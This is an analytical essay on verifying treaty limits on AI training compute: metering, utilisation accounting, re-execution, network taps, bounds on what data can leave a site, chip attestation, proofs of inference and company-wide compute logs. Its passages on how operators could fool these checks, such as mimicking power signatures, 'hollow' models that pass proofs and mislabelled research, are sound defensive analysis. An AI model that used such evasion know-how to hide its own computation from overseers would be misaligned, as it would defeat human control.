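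Nvidia reportedly refuses to sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. This limit is much looser than the BIS rule. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 50,000 to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, while the BIS limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

The European Union's AI Act requires the company that provides a model, rather than the company that rents out the chips, to report training compute. A separate EU law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for a few hundred H100s, to report their energy use and data traffic. Those reports could help a verifier find sites, but they don't identify customers. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to verify users' real identities for services such as internet access, but that duty doesn't extend to counting a customer's operations.

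### Privacy and commercial objections

The privacy objection is that providers would monitor their customers for the government. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme would cover only a few large companies and would mostly use data that providers already collect. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals and place fewer restrictions on data about companies. Providers could also keep the records themselves and hand them over only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

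These replies are fairly convincing for a domestic regulator, but the last one doesn't work for the three-provider case, in which no provider has grounds for suspicion. Adding up the totals requires some routine reporting. Providers could report only the customer's identity, the chip type and the hours, and leave out the detailed readings that might reveal how the customer trains its models.

Foreign customers also have reason to worry that a government could use the scheme to spy on them. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this risk, noting that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services when told to, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would share some of the information with Washington.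 That could work between allies, but it would leave the United States and China each relying on the other's government for the evidence.

The main commercial objection is that customers would move to countries with fewer rules, so compliant providers would lose business and the riskiest projects would go unmonitored. Compliance costs could also favour the largest providers. Heim and colleagues propose common international standards, modelled on those against money laundering, and suggest denying advanced chips to countries that don't adopt them. They concede that some countries might prefer to attract business with looser rules, and that the threat works only while the United States and its allies lead in chip-making. A threshold high enough to exempt small customers would reduce compliance costs, but it would also make it easier to split a large job into pieces that fall below the threshold.

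The hardest problem is that many of the largest developers don't rent from an independent company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and others have close financial ties to their providers, as OpenAI has had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that such firms have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and recommend whistleblower schemes and direct inspections. In a treaty between rival states, a verifier would have to suspect every provider that a government could pressure. The verifier could use providers' records to decide where to look, but would need evidence from outside the providers' control before relying on the compute totals in them.

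## Checking that declared work explains the chip-hours used

Inspectors at a known data centre can measure how many chip-hours it supplied without relying on billing records. Baker and colleagues suggest sealed electricity meters on the unit that feeds each server, with cameras to detect tampering. They expect many methods to work, because chip-hours are a coarse measure and the industry already bills by them. It is harder to decide how many of those hours the declared work explains. A chip may achieve anywhere from under 1 to about 90 per cent of its theoretical peak, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and no sensor measures that percentage directly.

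Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do the accounting. In the formulas, MFU is the utilisation that counts only operations the model needs, and HFU also counts repeated operations.

| Option | Total to explain | Amount the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assume efficient execution | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU) |
| B. Estimate operations from power | Operations estimated from sensor readings | Declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU) |
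| C. Match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose sensor readings match a verified workload |

All three options assume that the declared work really ran, which the verifier has to test separately.

### Assuming efficient execution

Suppose the meters at a site record 100 million H100-hours, or about 11,400 chips running for a year. The operator declares training runs totalling 1.44 × 10^26 operations. With a peak of 10^15 operations per second, an H100 can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. The number of hours the declared work explains depends on the utilisation the verifier assumes.

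| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 114 million | Impossible |
| 40% | 100 million | 0 |
| 45% | 89 million | 11 million |
| 50% | 80 million | 20 million |
| 55% | 73 million | 27 million |

At 35 per cent utilisation, the declared work would have needed more chip-hours than the site supplied. If the declaration is true, average utilisation was at least 40 per cent, but these figures don't show whether it was higher. At 40 per cent the declared work explains all the chip-hours, while at 50 per cent it leaves 20 million unexplained, enough for a hidden run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The operator may still be honest and have slower software. Meta's and Nvidia's utilisation figures for the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, differed by more than 10 percentage points.

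Baker and colleagues would have the verifier assume a high utilisation, so that an operator can't gain hidden hours by running more efficiently than expected. This could raise false alarms about honest operators with average software. To reduce them, they suggest assuming the best utilisation achieved in practice and offering technical help to any operator that falls short. They note that about 50 per cent utilisation is already common in training, so the help would give away only a limited advantage. Even so, it is hard to imagine either the United States or China letting the other's engineers tune its training software.

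The verifier also needs to assume a different percentage of peak performance for each kind of work. Suppose 20 million of the site's hours went to a chatbot that answers quickly but uses only 10 per cent of the chips' peak. The chatbot would perform 7.2 × 10^24 operations in that time. If the verifier assumed 50 per cent, those operations would account for only 4 million of the 20 million hours.

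This option produces a count of unexplained chip-hours and needs no new kind of sensor. However, Baker and colleagues still list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem.

### Estimating operations from power draw

The second option replaces the assumed utilisation with a measurement of electricity:

Total operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt

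The verifier multiplies the power draw at each moment by the number of operations the chip performs per joule, then adds up the results over the whole period. The number of operations per joule is hard to determine because it varies with the number format, how often the chip fetches data from memory, the clock speed, the temperature and even the wear on the hardware. Baker and colleagues think the verifier might only be able to narrow a chip's activity down to a list of possibilities, such as one number of operations if it was training and another if it was serving users. The operator would then have to show the results of one of the listed activities.

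Once the verifier has a total, it compares it with the declared operations multiplied by HFU ÷ MFU. The most cautious assumption is that the chips repeated nothing, which gives a ratio of 1. But an honest operator that recalculated all its intermediate results to save memory would have a ratio of 1.33. Its chips would have performed 1.92 × 10^26 operations for the 1.44 × 10^26 it declared, so a verifier that assumed a ratio of 1 would find 4.8 × 10^25 unexplained. The agreement could restrict recalculation, but Baker and colleagues expect this to make training considerably less efficient. This option suits inference better, because the ratio there is normally 1.

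*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested the idea on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Mauricio Baker is also the lead author of the RAND paper that proposed the idea. The operations measured used between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule each, so one joule could represent anywhere from about 50 billion operations to well over a trillion. Number format made the most difference, changing the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of almost 2, and where the chip stored them changed it by only about 4 per cent.

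They then calculated how much hidden work a power reading leaves possible. Energy sets one limit:

Hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, and the lower of the two limits applies. The table gives the worst case as a share of the work the card could do at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the format of the declared work. Each row adds to the knowledge or assumptions in the rows above it.

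| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work still possible |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.16 |
| Its energy cost, from running it again at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two tested model configurations | 0.071 |
| The card was loaded with work throughout | 0.059 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed. The worst case occurs when declared work takes up 42 per cent of the card's capacity. Hidden work could then fill the other 58 per cent of the time without the energy total exposing it. At higher utilisation, the card's free time limits hidden work more tightly than the energy total does, so the power reading adds nothing to what the verifier can already rule out from the card's capacity. This is a serious problem for this option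 because ordinary training runs at about 40 to 50 per cent utilisation.

These figures are upper bounds, and a real operator may not be able to reach them. To see how close an operator could get, Kimpson and colleagues made pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one with only declared work and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the card's capacity.

The 0.059 at the bottom of the table is much better, but the verifier can't rely on it yet because it depends on knowing the clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say no ready-to-use method exists for establishing that speed. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work would only reduce 1.16 to about 1. They also took their readings from the card's own energy counter instead of an external meter, and have not extended the calculation to a whole data centre. Even if 0.059 held for the H100 site above, it would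 leave room for about 2 × 10^25 hidden operations.

A few standard meters can measure the power used by a whole data centre, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling, networking and ordinary processors. Meters closer to the chips would help, but measuring each chip precisely may require changing the design of the server. Some small variations would remain wherever the meters were placed. Meta, for instance, found that Llama's training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

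### Matching physical signatures

Under the third option, the verifier works out what pattern of power draw and network traffic a declared workload should produce, then counts the chip-hours that match that pattern. It could find the expected pattern by modelling the workload or by running it on similar hardware that the verifier trusts.

This gives a yes or no for each stretch of chip time, and adding up the stretches gives a quantity. It also complements the first option, because if an operator began running more efficiently than the verifier had assumed, the change might show up as an unfamiliar pattern.

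Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might defeat this check by reproducing the expected pattern in fewer chip-hours than the declared work should take, and they want researchers to find out whether this is practical. Published classifiers have mostly been tested on workloads from operators who weren't trying to deceive anyone. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which such classifiers became less accurate when the workload was disguised. They also think a detailed power trace is more likely to show what kind of work ran than how much.

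Some legitimate work, such as a climate simulation on the same chips, will match no AI pattern. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to other processors, agreeing on a separate check, or letting inspectors look at it if it isn't sensitive.

### Running part of the work again

An operator could account for its chip-hours by declaring work that never happened. The verifier can test for this by re-executing declared work. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals. The verifier picks one at random, reruns the declared code and data from that point, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. For inference, it reruns a declared request and compares the new answer with the original.

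Each check gives a yes-or-no result, but the rerun can also supply a quantity. With software profilers or the counters inside the chip, the verifier can count the operations in the sample and estimate the total. It can also measure how fast the code runs, which is much better than arguing over whether to assume a utilisation of 40 or 50 per cent. Suppose the operator's code from the example above reaches 42 per cent on the verifier's own H100s. The declared work then explains 95 million of the 100 million chip-hours. The remaining 5 million might have been lost to breakdowns, which the operator's repair records should show.

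The verifier still has to make sure that the operator hasn't declared the same work twice or designed the code and data only to pass the check. Baker and colleagues regard detecting such code and data as an unsolved problem.

Honest work may not give exactly the same result twice, which makes it harder to check. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 0.4 to 100, get 100.4 and round it to 100. Adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. But if it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among many circuits, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip is handling together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word a model outputs, and that changes the rest of the answer.

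The verifier can either tolerate small numerical differences or reproduce the original order of additions exactly. One tolerant method, DiFR, tests statistically whether the declared model plausibly produced an answer. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, Cankaya argues for exact reproduction. The operator would record the chip type, the model's exact parameters, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests changes while the model is serving users, so the extra record is one whole number per step. The verifier wouldn't need identical hardware, because software can imitate the order in which the original chips added the numbers.

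Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, an open model about a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. He describes the software as a proof of concept that he hasn't tried to make efficient. The engineering firm Amodo writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is building a larger test, which combines DiFR with network recording on a rack of Nvidia H200s, but it doesn't report any results yet.

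### Recording network traffic

Re-execution checks only the work the operator chooses to declare. Cankaya's working paper proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, so that the declaration has to account for all of it.

Devices called network taps copy the traffic on each cable and compute a digital fingerprint of every batch of data. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a set of sealed computers in the operator's building. These computers rerun the work and release little more than the verdict. If the data is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, the operator fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the two sides would need an agreed way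 to find out which.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Simple glass splitters send the same signal to both sides, so the operator can recompute each fingerprint and confirm that nothing else is leaving its site. The sealed room would hold at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. It would release a verdict only if all the clusters agreed. Both sides would have to inspect the splitters and guard the site, but these are much easier to examine than a modern chip.

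Many of the parts exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and telephone companies use taps for lawful interception. Cankaya considers high-speed fingerprinting mostly solved as a research problem, though he knows of no commercial product. The complete system is still a design, and so is the gateway that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). The gateway would also remove information hidden in the timing of messages or in their address labels. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

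Inference is easier to monitor this way than training. A model serving users can run on a few hundred chips, and the traffic crossing their boundary is mostly text and files. A training run may occupy the whole data centre. The verifier would then have to draw the boundary around all of it or tap the much faster connections between the chips, where it could probably record only random samples.

The recordings don't directly show how many operations ran, because a hidden job could in principle run without sending anything out. Cankaya suggests simulating how much memory and processing time the declared work should have taken, then comparing that with what the chips produced. This would give a measure of compute from the recordings, but the research on it is unpublished. He doubts that a total of training operations is enough to prevent secret development anyway, and designed his system to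 identify each pass through a model.

He also describes a check for chips that the operator reports as idle. The verifier fills their memory with random data and asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments, which leaves no room for a hidden model. For a group of a few hundred chips, filling the working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling the storage drives would take hours. Each test covers only one moment, so the verifier would have to repeat it. Amodo has published early experiments.

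### Limiting what can leave the site

A hidden training run is of little use if its results can't get out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, an abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a system based on this idea. All traffic passes through a device that the verifier controls, which records fingerprints of the encrypted data. The verifier then picks an output at random and asks the operator to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it. The computation could be rerun in an enclosure that either side controls, or a cryptographic proof could replace the rerun.

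The result is measured in bits instead of operations. For example, if the rerun of a language model gives the token that was sent a probability of 99 per cent, that token can carry only about 0.015 bits of unexplained information. A site that sends out 10 billion such tokens a day could then leak about 18 megabytes daily. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so smuggling them out this way would take about 120 years.

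This approach handles inexact repetition well, since a poor match between the rerun and the original only raises the number of unexplained bits. It also gives the verifier a reason to care about leaks that bypass the network. Cankaya thinks defences could realistically keep physical leaks, such as radio signals, below kilobits per second. A leak of one kilobit per second would add another 11 megabytes a day.

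But 18 megabytes is a lot of text. An operator could keep a secret model inside and send out the research findings or computer code it produces, which might be worth more to a government than the model itself. The agreement would also have to last, because the operator could keep the model until the monitoring ended. A limit on information is a useful addition to a compute limit, but it can't show that anyone has complied with the compute limit. The abstract describes a plan for a prototype and reports no measurements.

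### Reports from the chips themselves

If chips kept a trustworthy record of their own work, much of this checking would be unnecessary. AI chips already have some of the necessary features. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and confidential computing can prove which program is running. Combined with the chip's own counters, these features could in principle give the verifier both a measure of the work done and proof of which code did it.

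It is hard to trust a report from hardware that the inspected party owns and may have manufactured. Such reports depend on tamper-resistant connections and verified monitoring software, which Kimpson and colleagues say do not yet exist. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers would first need to design security features that everyone can examine, manufacturers would have to put them into leading chips, and inspectors would need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

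Cankaya thinks researchers should give very low priority to making AI chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing how it treats the silicon, without altering the visible circuits, and that this is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust and, by his account, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

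The disagreement is partly about time. Baker and colleagues consider what built-in features could eventually achieve, while Cankaya wants something that inspectors could install within weeks or months. For an agreement in the next few years, Cankaya is probably right, because it would mostly cover chips that companies already own. Some tests of what those chips can offer are under way. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it, and the team will publish its failures as well as its successes.

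### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier confirm that a computation gave a stated result without repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the secret inputs, such as the model's parameters. Proofs don't require a sealed room or trusted cluster, which is why Cankaya would switch to them if they took little enough compute.

Proving which model produced an answer now takes much less computation than it used to. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that generates such proofs. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, then attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

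Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 to 21 seconds. Preparing the model takes 39 minutes and is enough for about 16 million requests. Making the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load.

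An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's speed, that would take nine seconds. *Sable* (2026) reports a similar proving time for another recent system, 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token on a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with FlashProve's 0.56 per active parameter. The Sable system reproduces every rounding step exactly but doesn't yet keep the model secret.

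Even at these speeds, proving every answer would take about 70 times as many GPUs as running the service, so a verifier would have to check a sample. Cankaya calculated that if 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 did nothing but make proofs with zkLLM, an older and slower system, they could produce about 11,000 a day. If a day's proofs all passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.028 per cent of the declared answers broke the rules. A single GPU running FlashProve could make more than 9,000 proofs a day, although for requests half as long.

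FlashProve has limits that matter for a treaty. Infobae lists several from Anthropic's technical report:

- It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations.
- It works only with mixture-of-experts models.
- It covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always gives the same answer to the same question, so an answer from a normal service might differ.
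- It hides the parameters but not the model's design, and the time taken to make a proof might reveal something about the parameters.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the FlashProve paper, the formally checked protocol and the working code all match. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* says that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use FlashProve.

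A proof of this kind gives a yes-or-no result for one response. The verifier knows roughly how many operations each token needs, so it can calculate a minimum amount of computation from a set of proofs. A 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick takes about 3.5 × 10^13 operations, so about 41,000 proven requests would account for one H100-hour at 40 per cent utilisation. But the proofs don't show which chips produced the responses, when, or how long they took. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research on "hollow" models that can pass proofs of inference with little computation, which would let an operator claim more work than its chips had done.

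FlashProve doesn't cover training, where most of the proposed limits apply. Some researchers want to extend proofs to cover training runs and the total compute each one used, while keeping the overhead to a few per cent. Nobody has done this for a frontier model. If they succeed, a treaty verifier could get an exact count of operations for each declared run without seeing the code or data. The verifier would still need meters on the other chips, because an operator wouldn't offer a proof of a run it was trying to hide.

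## Counting a company's total compute instead of single training runs

Even an exact proof of the operations in a declared run would depend on how the two sides had defined a run. The obvious definition, from random parameters to a finished model, fits a developer that trains one model on one group of chips from start to finish. Developers now often work differently, so some proposals would monitor all the compute a company uses.

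### Where one run stops and another starts

Chips that train a model together normally exchange their corrections to the parameters after every batch, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections. Developers can reduce the traffic by giving each site its own copy of the model. Each site trains its copy on many batches before sending the others the accumulated changes, and every site then adopts the average. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way, the sites worked alone for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes synchronising. An inspector at one site would have seen a small training run with regular interruptions.

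Developers can also spread training over time by training an old model further instead of building a replacement from scratch. If the law counts each round of training separately, each may stay below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found Executive Order 14110 unclear on this point. California's vetoed SB 1047 would apparently have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations.

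Besides distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos discuss expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of training a new one from scratch. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute. The earlier model's training contributed to the result but ended before the new run began.

Inference causes a similar difficulty when developers train on its output. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* raises the possibility of self-improvement through "iterated distillation and amplification". In each round, the model uses extra computation to find better answers than it would normally give, and the developer then trains it to give such answers directly. The improved model starts the next round, so inference and training alternate with no obvious last round.

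### The scale of decentralised training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between one developer that uses several sites and a community that pools its chips over the internet. A large company could train on a very large scale across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Data centres of that size are easy to find, so a treaty would mainly need wording that counts the compute at a company's sites together.

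Community projects are much smaller. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of the compute used for the biggest models of the time, such as Grok 4. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 4.8 × 10^23 operations for Covenant-72B, the largest published run that averaged separate copies of a model. That is about half the level at which the MIRI draft's ban begins and a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

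Decentralised training projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the projects' developers can gather enough chips this decade. But the projects are much closer to fixed compute thresholds than to the frontier. One more year of 20-fold growth would take a run the size of Covenant-72B to about 10^25 operations. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, had enough capacity at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

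Averaging separate copies wastes some of this compute. Going from one copy to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, so the number of operations overstates what a widely distributed run achieves. Rahman concludes from simulations that training on many small sites could still exceed existing thresholds, though the simulations extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies. He recommends chip tracking and whistleblower programmes.

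### Most research compute goes to other work

Even a perfect definition of a training run would leave out most of the computing a developer does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

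The estimate is rough because Epoch AI took OpenAI's total spending from press reports and estimated for itself what each released model cost to train. It also compared spending in 2024 with models released between April 2024 and March 2025, and its figure for final runs excludes the trial runs before them. But it has since found that other AI companies also spend more on experiments than on final runs.

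Developers use experiments to find better algorithms and to learn which large runs are worth doing, so experiments matter to anyone trying to slow AI development. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learned what had worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The size of the largest run can also be a poor guide to a company's progress. OpenAI historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 was an exception. A verifier who watched only final runs might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was holding back.

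### Adding related runs together

Lawmakers can deal with some of these problems by adding up the compute from separate runs. The EU AI Act's threshold, for example, applies to "cumulative" compute, which includes fine-tuning.

Pistillo and Villalobos think counting all fine-tuning would be impractical. In December 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. If the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B counted toward every modified version of it, anyone who adjusted it slightly would have a model above the EU's threshold.

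They would instead count fine-tuning only if a single round, or all rounds together, used more than 15 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. They derive this threshold from DeepMind's research on Chinchilla, which related a language model's prediction error to its training compute. They take a 2 per cent fall in error as the smallest statistically significant improvement. On the Chinchilla relationship, that requires multiplying the compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, and they round this 14.4 per cent increase up to 15.

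Under this rule, a model that took 9.5 × 10^25 operations could receive another 1.4 × 10^25 and still officially count as below 10^26. That would be tolerable in a domestic law. A more serious weakness is that a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly improve a particular skill, as it did for mathematics in the *s1* project.

For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold. A student model that took 2 × 10^24 operations to train might then count as 2 × 10^25. But the savings in their own examples vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, while another project reported a 50-fold saving. An auditor can check how many operations the student took, but choosing a multiplier for the teacher's help requires judgement.

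A treaty could also add up all the compute a developer used on related models within, say, twelve months. Old work would then eventually stop counting, but the rule would be poorly suited to a ban. With a limit of 10^24 operations in any twelve months, a developer could use 9 × 10^23 operations on the same model every year and reach 2.7 × 10^24 after three years without violating the limit.

Defining a run by the model's ancestry would be safer. The total would include every operation that helped change the model's parameters since they were randomly initialized, at any site and at any time. If a developer merged several copies, the verifier would add their totals and count any shared ancestor once. A treaty would then need a time window only for experiments and generated data that don't belong to a single model. It would still need a separate rule, such as the MIRI draft's limit on further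 training, for models that are already public.

The verifier would depend on the developer's records to establish a model's ancestry, and a developer could present a continuation of an old model as a new one. If a treaty regulated developers instead of single models, the exact boundary of each training run would matter less.

### Logging everything a company runs

Dean and Larsen propose measuring a slowdown by the share of each company's compute that goes to making models more capable. A company would log all its chip-hours under four headings: research and development, inference for customers, inference for its own use, and monitoring.

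For each research job, the log would record the basic details, the AI agent that started it, and any jobs it started in turn, so an auditor could follow automated work from one job to the next. Inference entries would show whether the answers were later used in training. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities".

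Any work that makes models more capable belongs in the capabilities category, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experimenting with algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. The table shows Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, which uses invented figures.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
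| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the answers later feed into training | 2% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In one illustration of a slowdown, capabilities work falls from 66 per cent of compute to 20 per cent, and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

The company would publish its compute shares with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the third-party auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities went to capabilities work, the sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. At 2 per cent, the chance would be about 45 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise from the company's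 own description that the project was mislabelled.

Counting a company's total compute would avoid the need to decide whether training split across ten sites or three stages was one run, because all the chip-hours would go into the same total. Outsiders can also roughly check that total. For example, Epoch AI has estimated OpenAI's total compute from the electrical capacity of its data centres.

The boundary of the company can also be unclear. SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the rules would have to specify whose log includes those hours. Dean and Larsen think using outside compute is one of the most worrying ways to cheat.

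Limiting the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities work also doesn't limit the amount. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If a company's usable compute tripled in a year while its capabilities share fell from 66 to 20 per cent, capabilities work would still get 91 per cent as much compute as before. A treaty intended to slow development would therefore need to limit chip-hours as well as the percentage.

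### What an error of 6 per cent would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown", because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. A company could use outside compute or label capabilities work as something else. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

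They claim that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under that pressure. This is an argument about a proposed system, and they do not specify in their summary what the 6 per cent is a percentage of. Suppose a company reports that 20 per cent of its compute went to capabilities work. If the error is 6 per cent of all its compute, the true share could be 26 per cent, which is 30 per cent more capabilities work than it declared. If the error is 6 per cent of the capabilities work itself, the true share could be at most about 21 per cent.

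How hard a 6 per cent limit would be to achieve also depends on which errors it covers. An auditor with a list of a company's chips can estimate how many chip-hours are missing from its log. But the list wouldn't cover work that another firm did for the company, and two honest auditors might disagree about the purpose of a project even if the company had logged it perfectly. Limiting all these errors combined to 6 per cent would be a remarkable achievement. A 6 per cent limit on missing hours alone would be close to the 5 per cent error that earlier calculations assumed for a large data centre, and it would leave disputes about purpose unresolved.

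Even an error of 6 per cent of all compute would leave room for very large training runs. Within that margin, a company with a million H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 2.9 × 10^25 operations every two weeks, nearly three times the EU's threshold of 10^25. The method therefore couldn't enforce a ban on individual runs of that threshold size. It could confirm a large slowdown, though, because a fall from 66 to 20 per cent is far greater than the possible error.

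Hidden compute may also bring a company less progress than the amount of compute suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so US companies could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than people expect. By the same reasoning, a company that secretly did 30 per cent more capabilities work would gain only a modest advantage. That advantage could still grow if the extra work led to better algorithms.

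### Separating capabilities work from safety work

Counting a company's total compute avoids having to decide where each training run starts and ends, but someone still has to judge the purpose of each job. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that capabilities work is hard to define and has many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute classified as non-capabilities work. An auditor would have to predict the effects of research to know whether a company met that condition.

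The AI Futures Project, which published Plan A, says in *How to pace the US frontier* that the distinction between safety and capabilities research is "very difficult for a regulator to draw". Companies know much more about their research than regulators do, and most projects are probably a mixture of the two. For example, developers use fine-tuning to align models with human preferences, but Pistillo and Villalobos note that developers also consider one form of it, training a model to follow instructions, essential for bringing out the model's capabilities.

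Dean and Larsen would count mixed work as capabilities work. This rule makes mislabelling harder to excuse, but it could also put much useful safety research under the cap. A company that had to cut its capabilities share might drop that research first, because it brings in less money than training a better model.

The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the question by requiring publication. For example, companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results they published, with limited exceptions. A company that labelled capabilities research as safety research would fund all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

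This would not separate the two kinds of research completely. In modelling the effects, the AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 per cent spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent spent directly on them, in effect doubling the 5 per cent left for capabilities research. Companies might also avoid using their best code in experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The project therefore suggests starting with a safety requirement of about 5 per cent. Under a treaty, publication would also give each country the other's discoveries, including any that made models more capable. Governments might object to that more than companies would.

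The Institute for Progress prefers a narrower target than Dean and Larsen's broad category. It would first identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move compute away from them only if the research passed a threshold. This would spare more ordinary research, but auditors would have to make finer distinctions. Proposals also differ on compulsory publication. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want companies to publish more about the science of AI progress and the automation of their research, but would limit legal requirements to information about managing risks.

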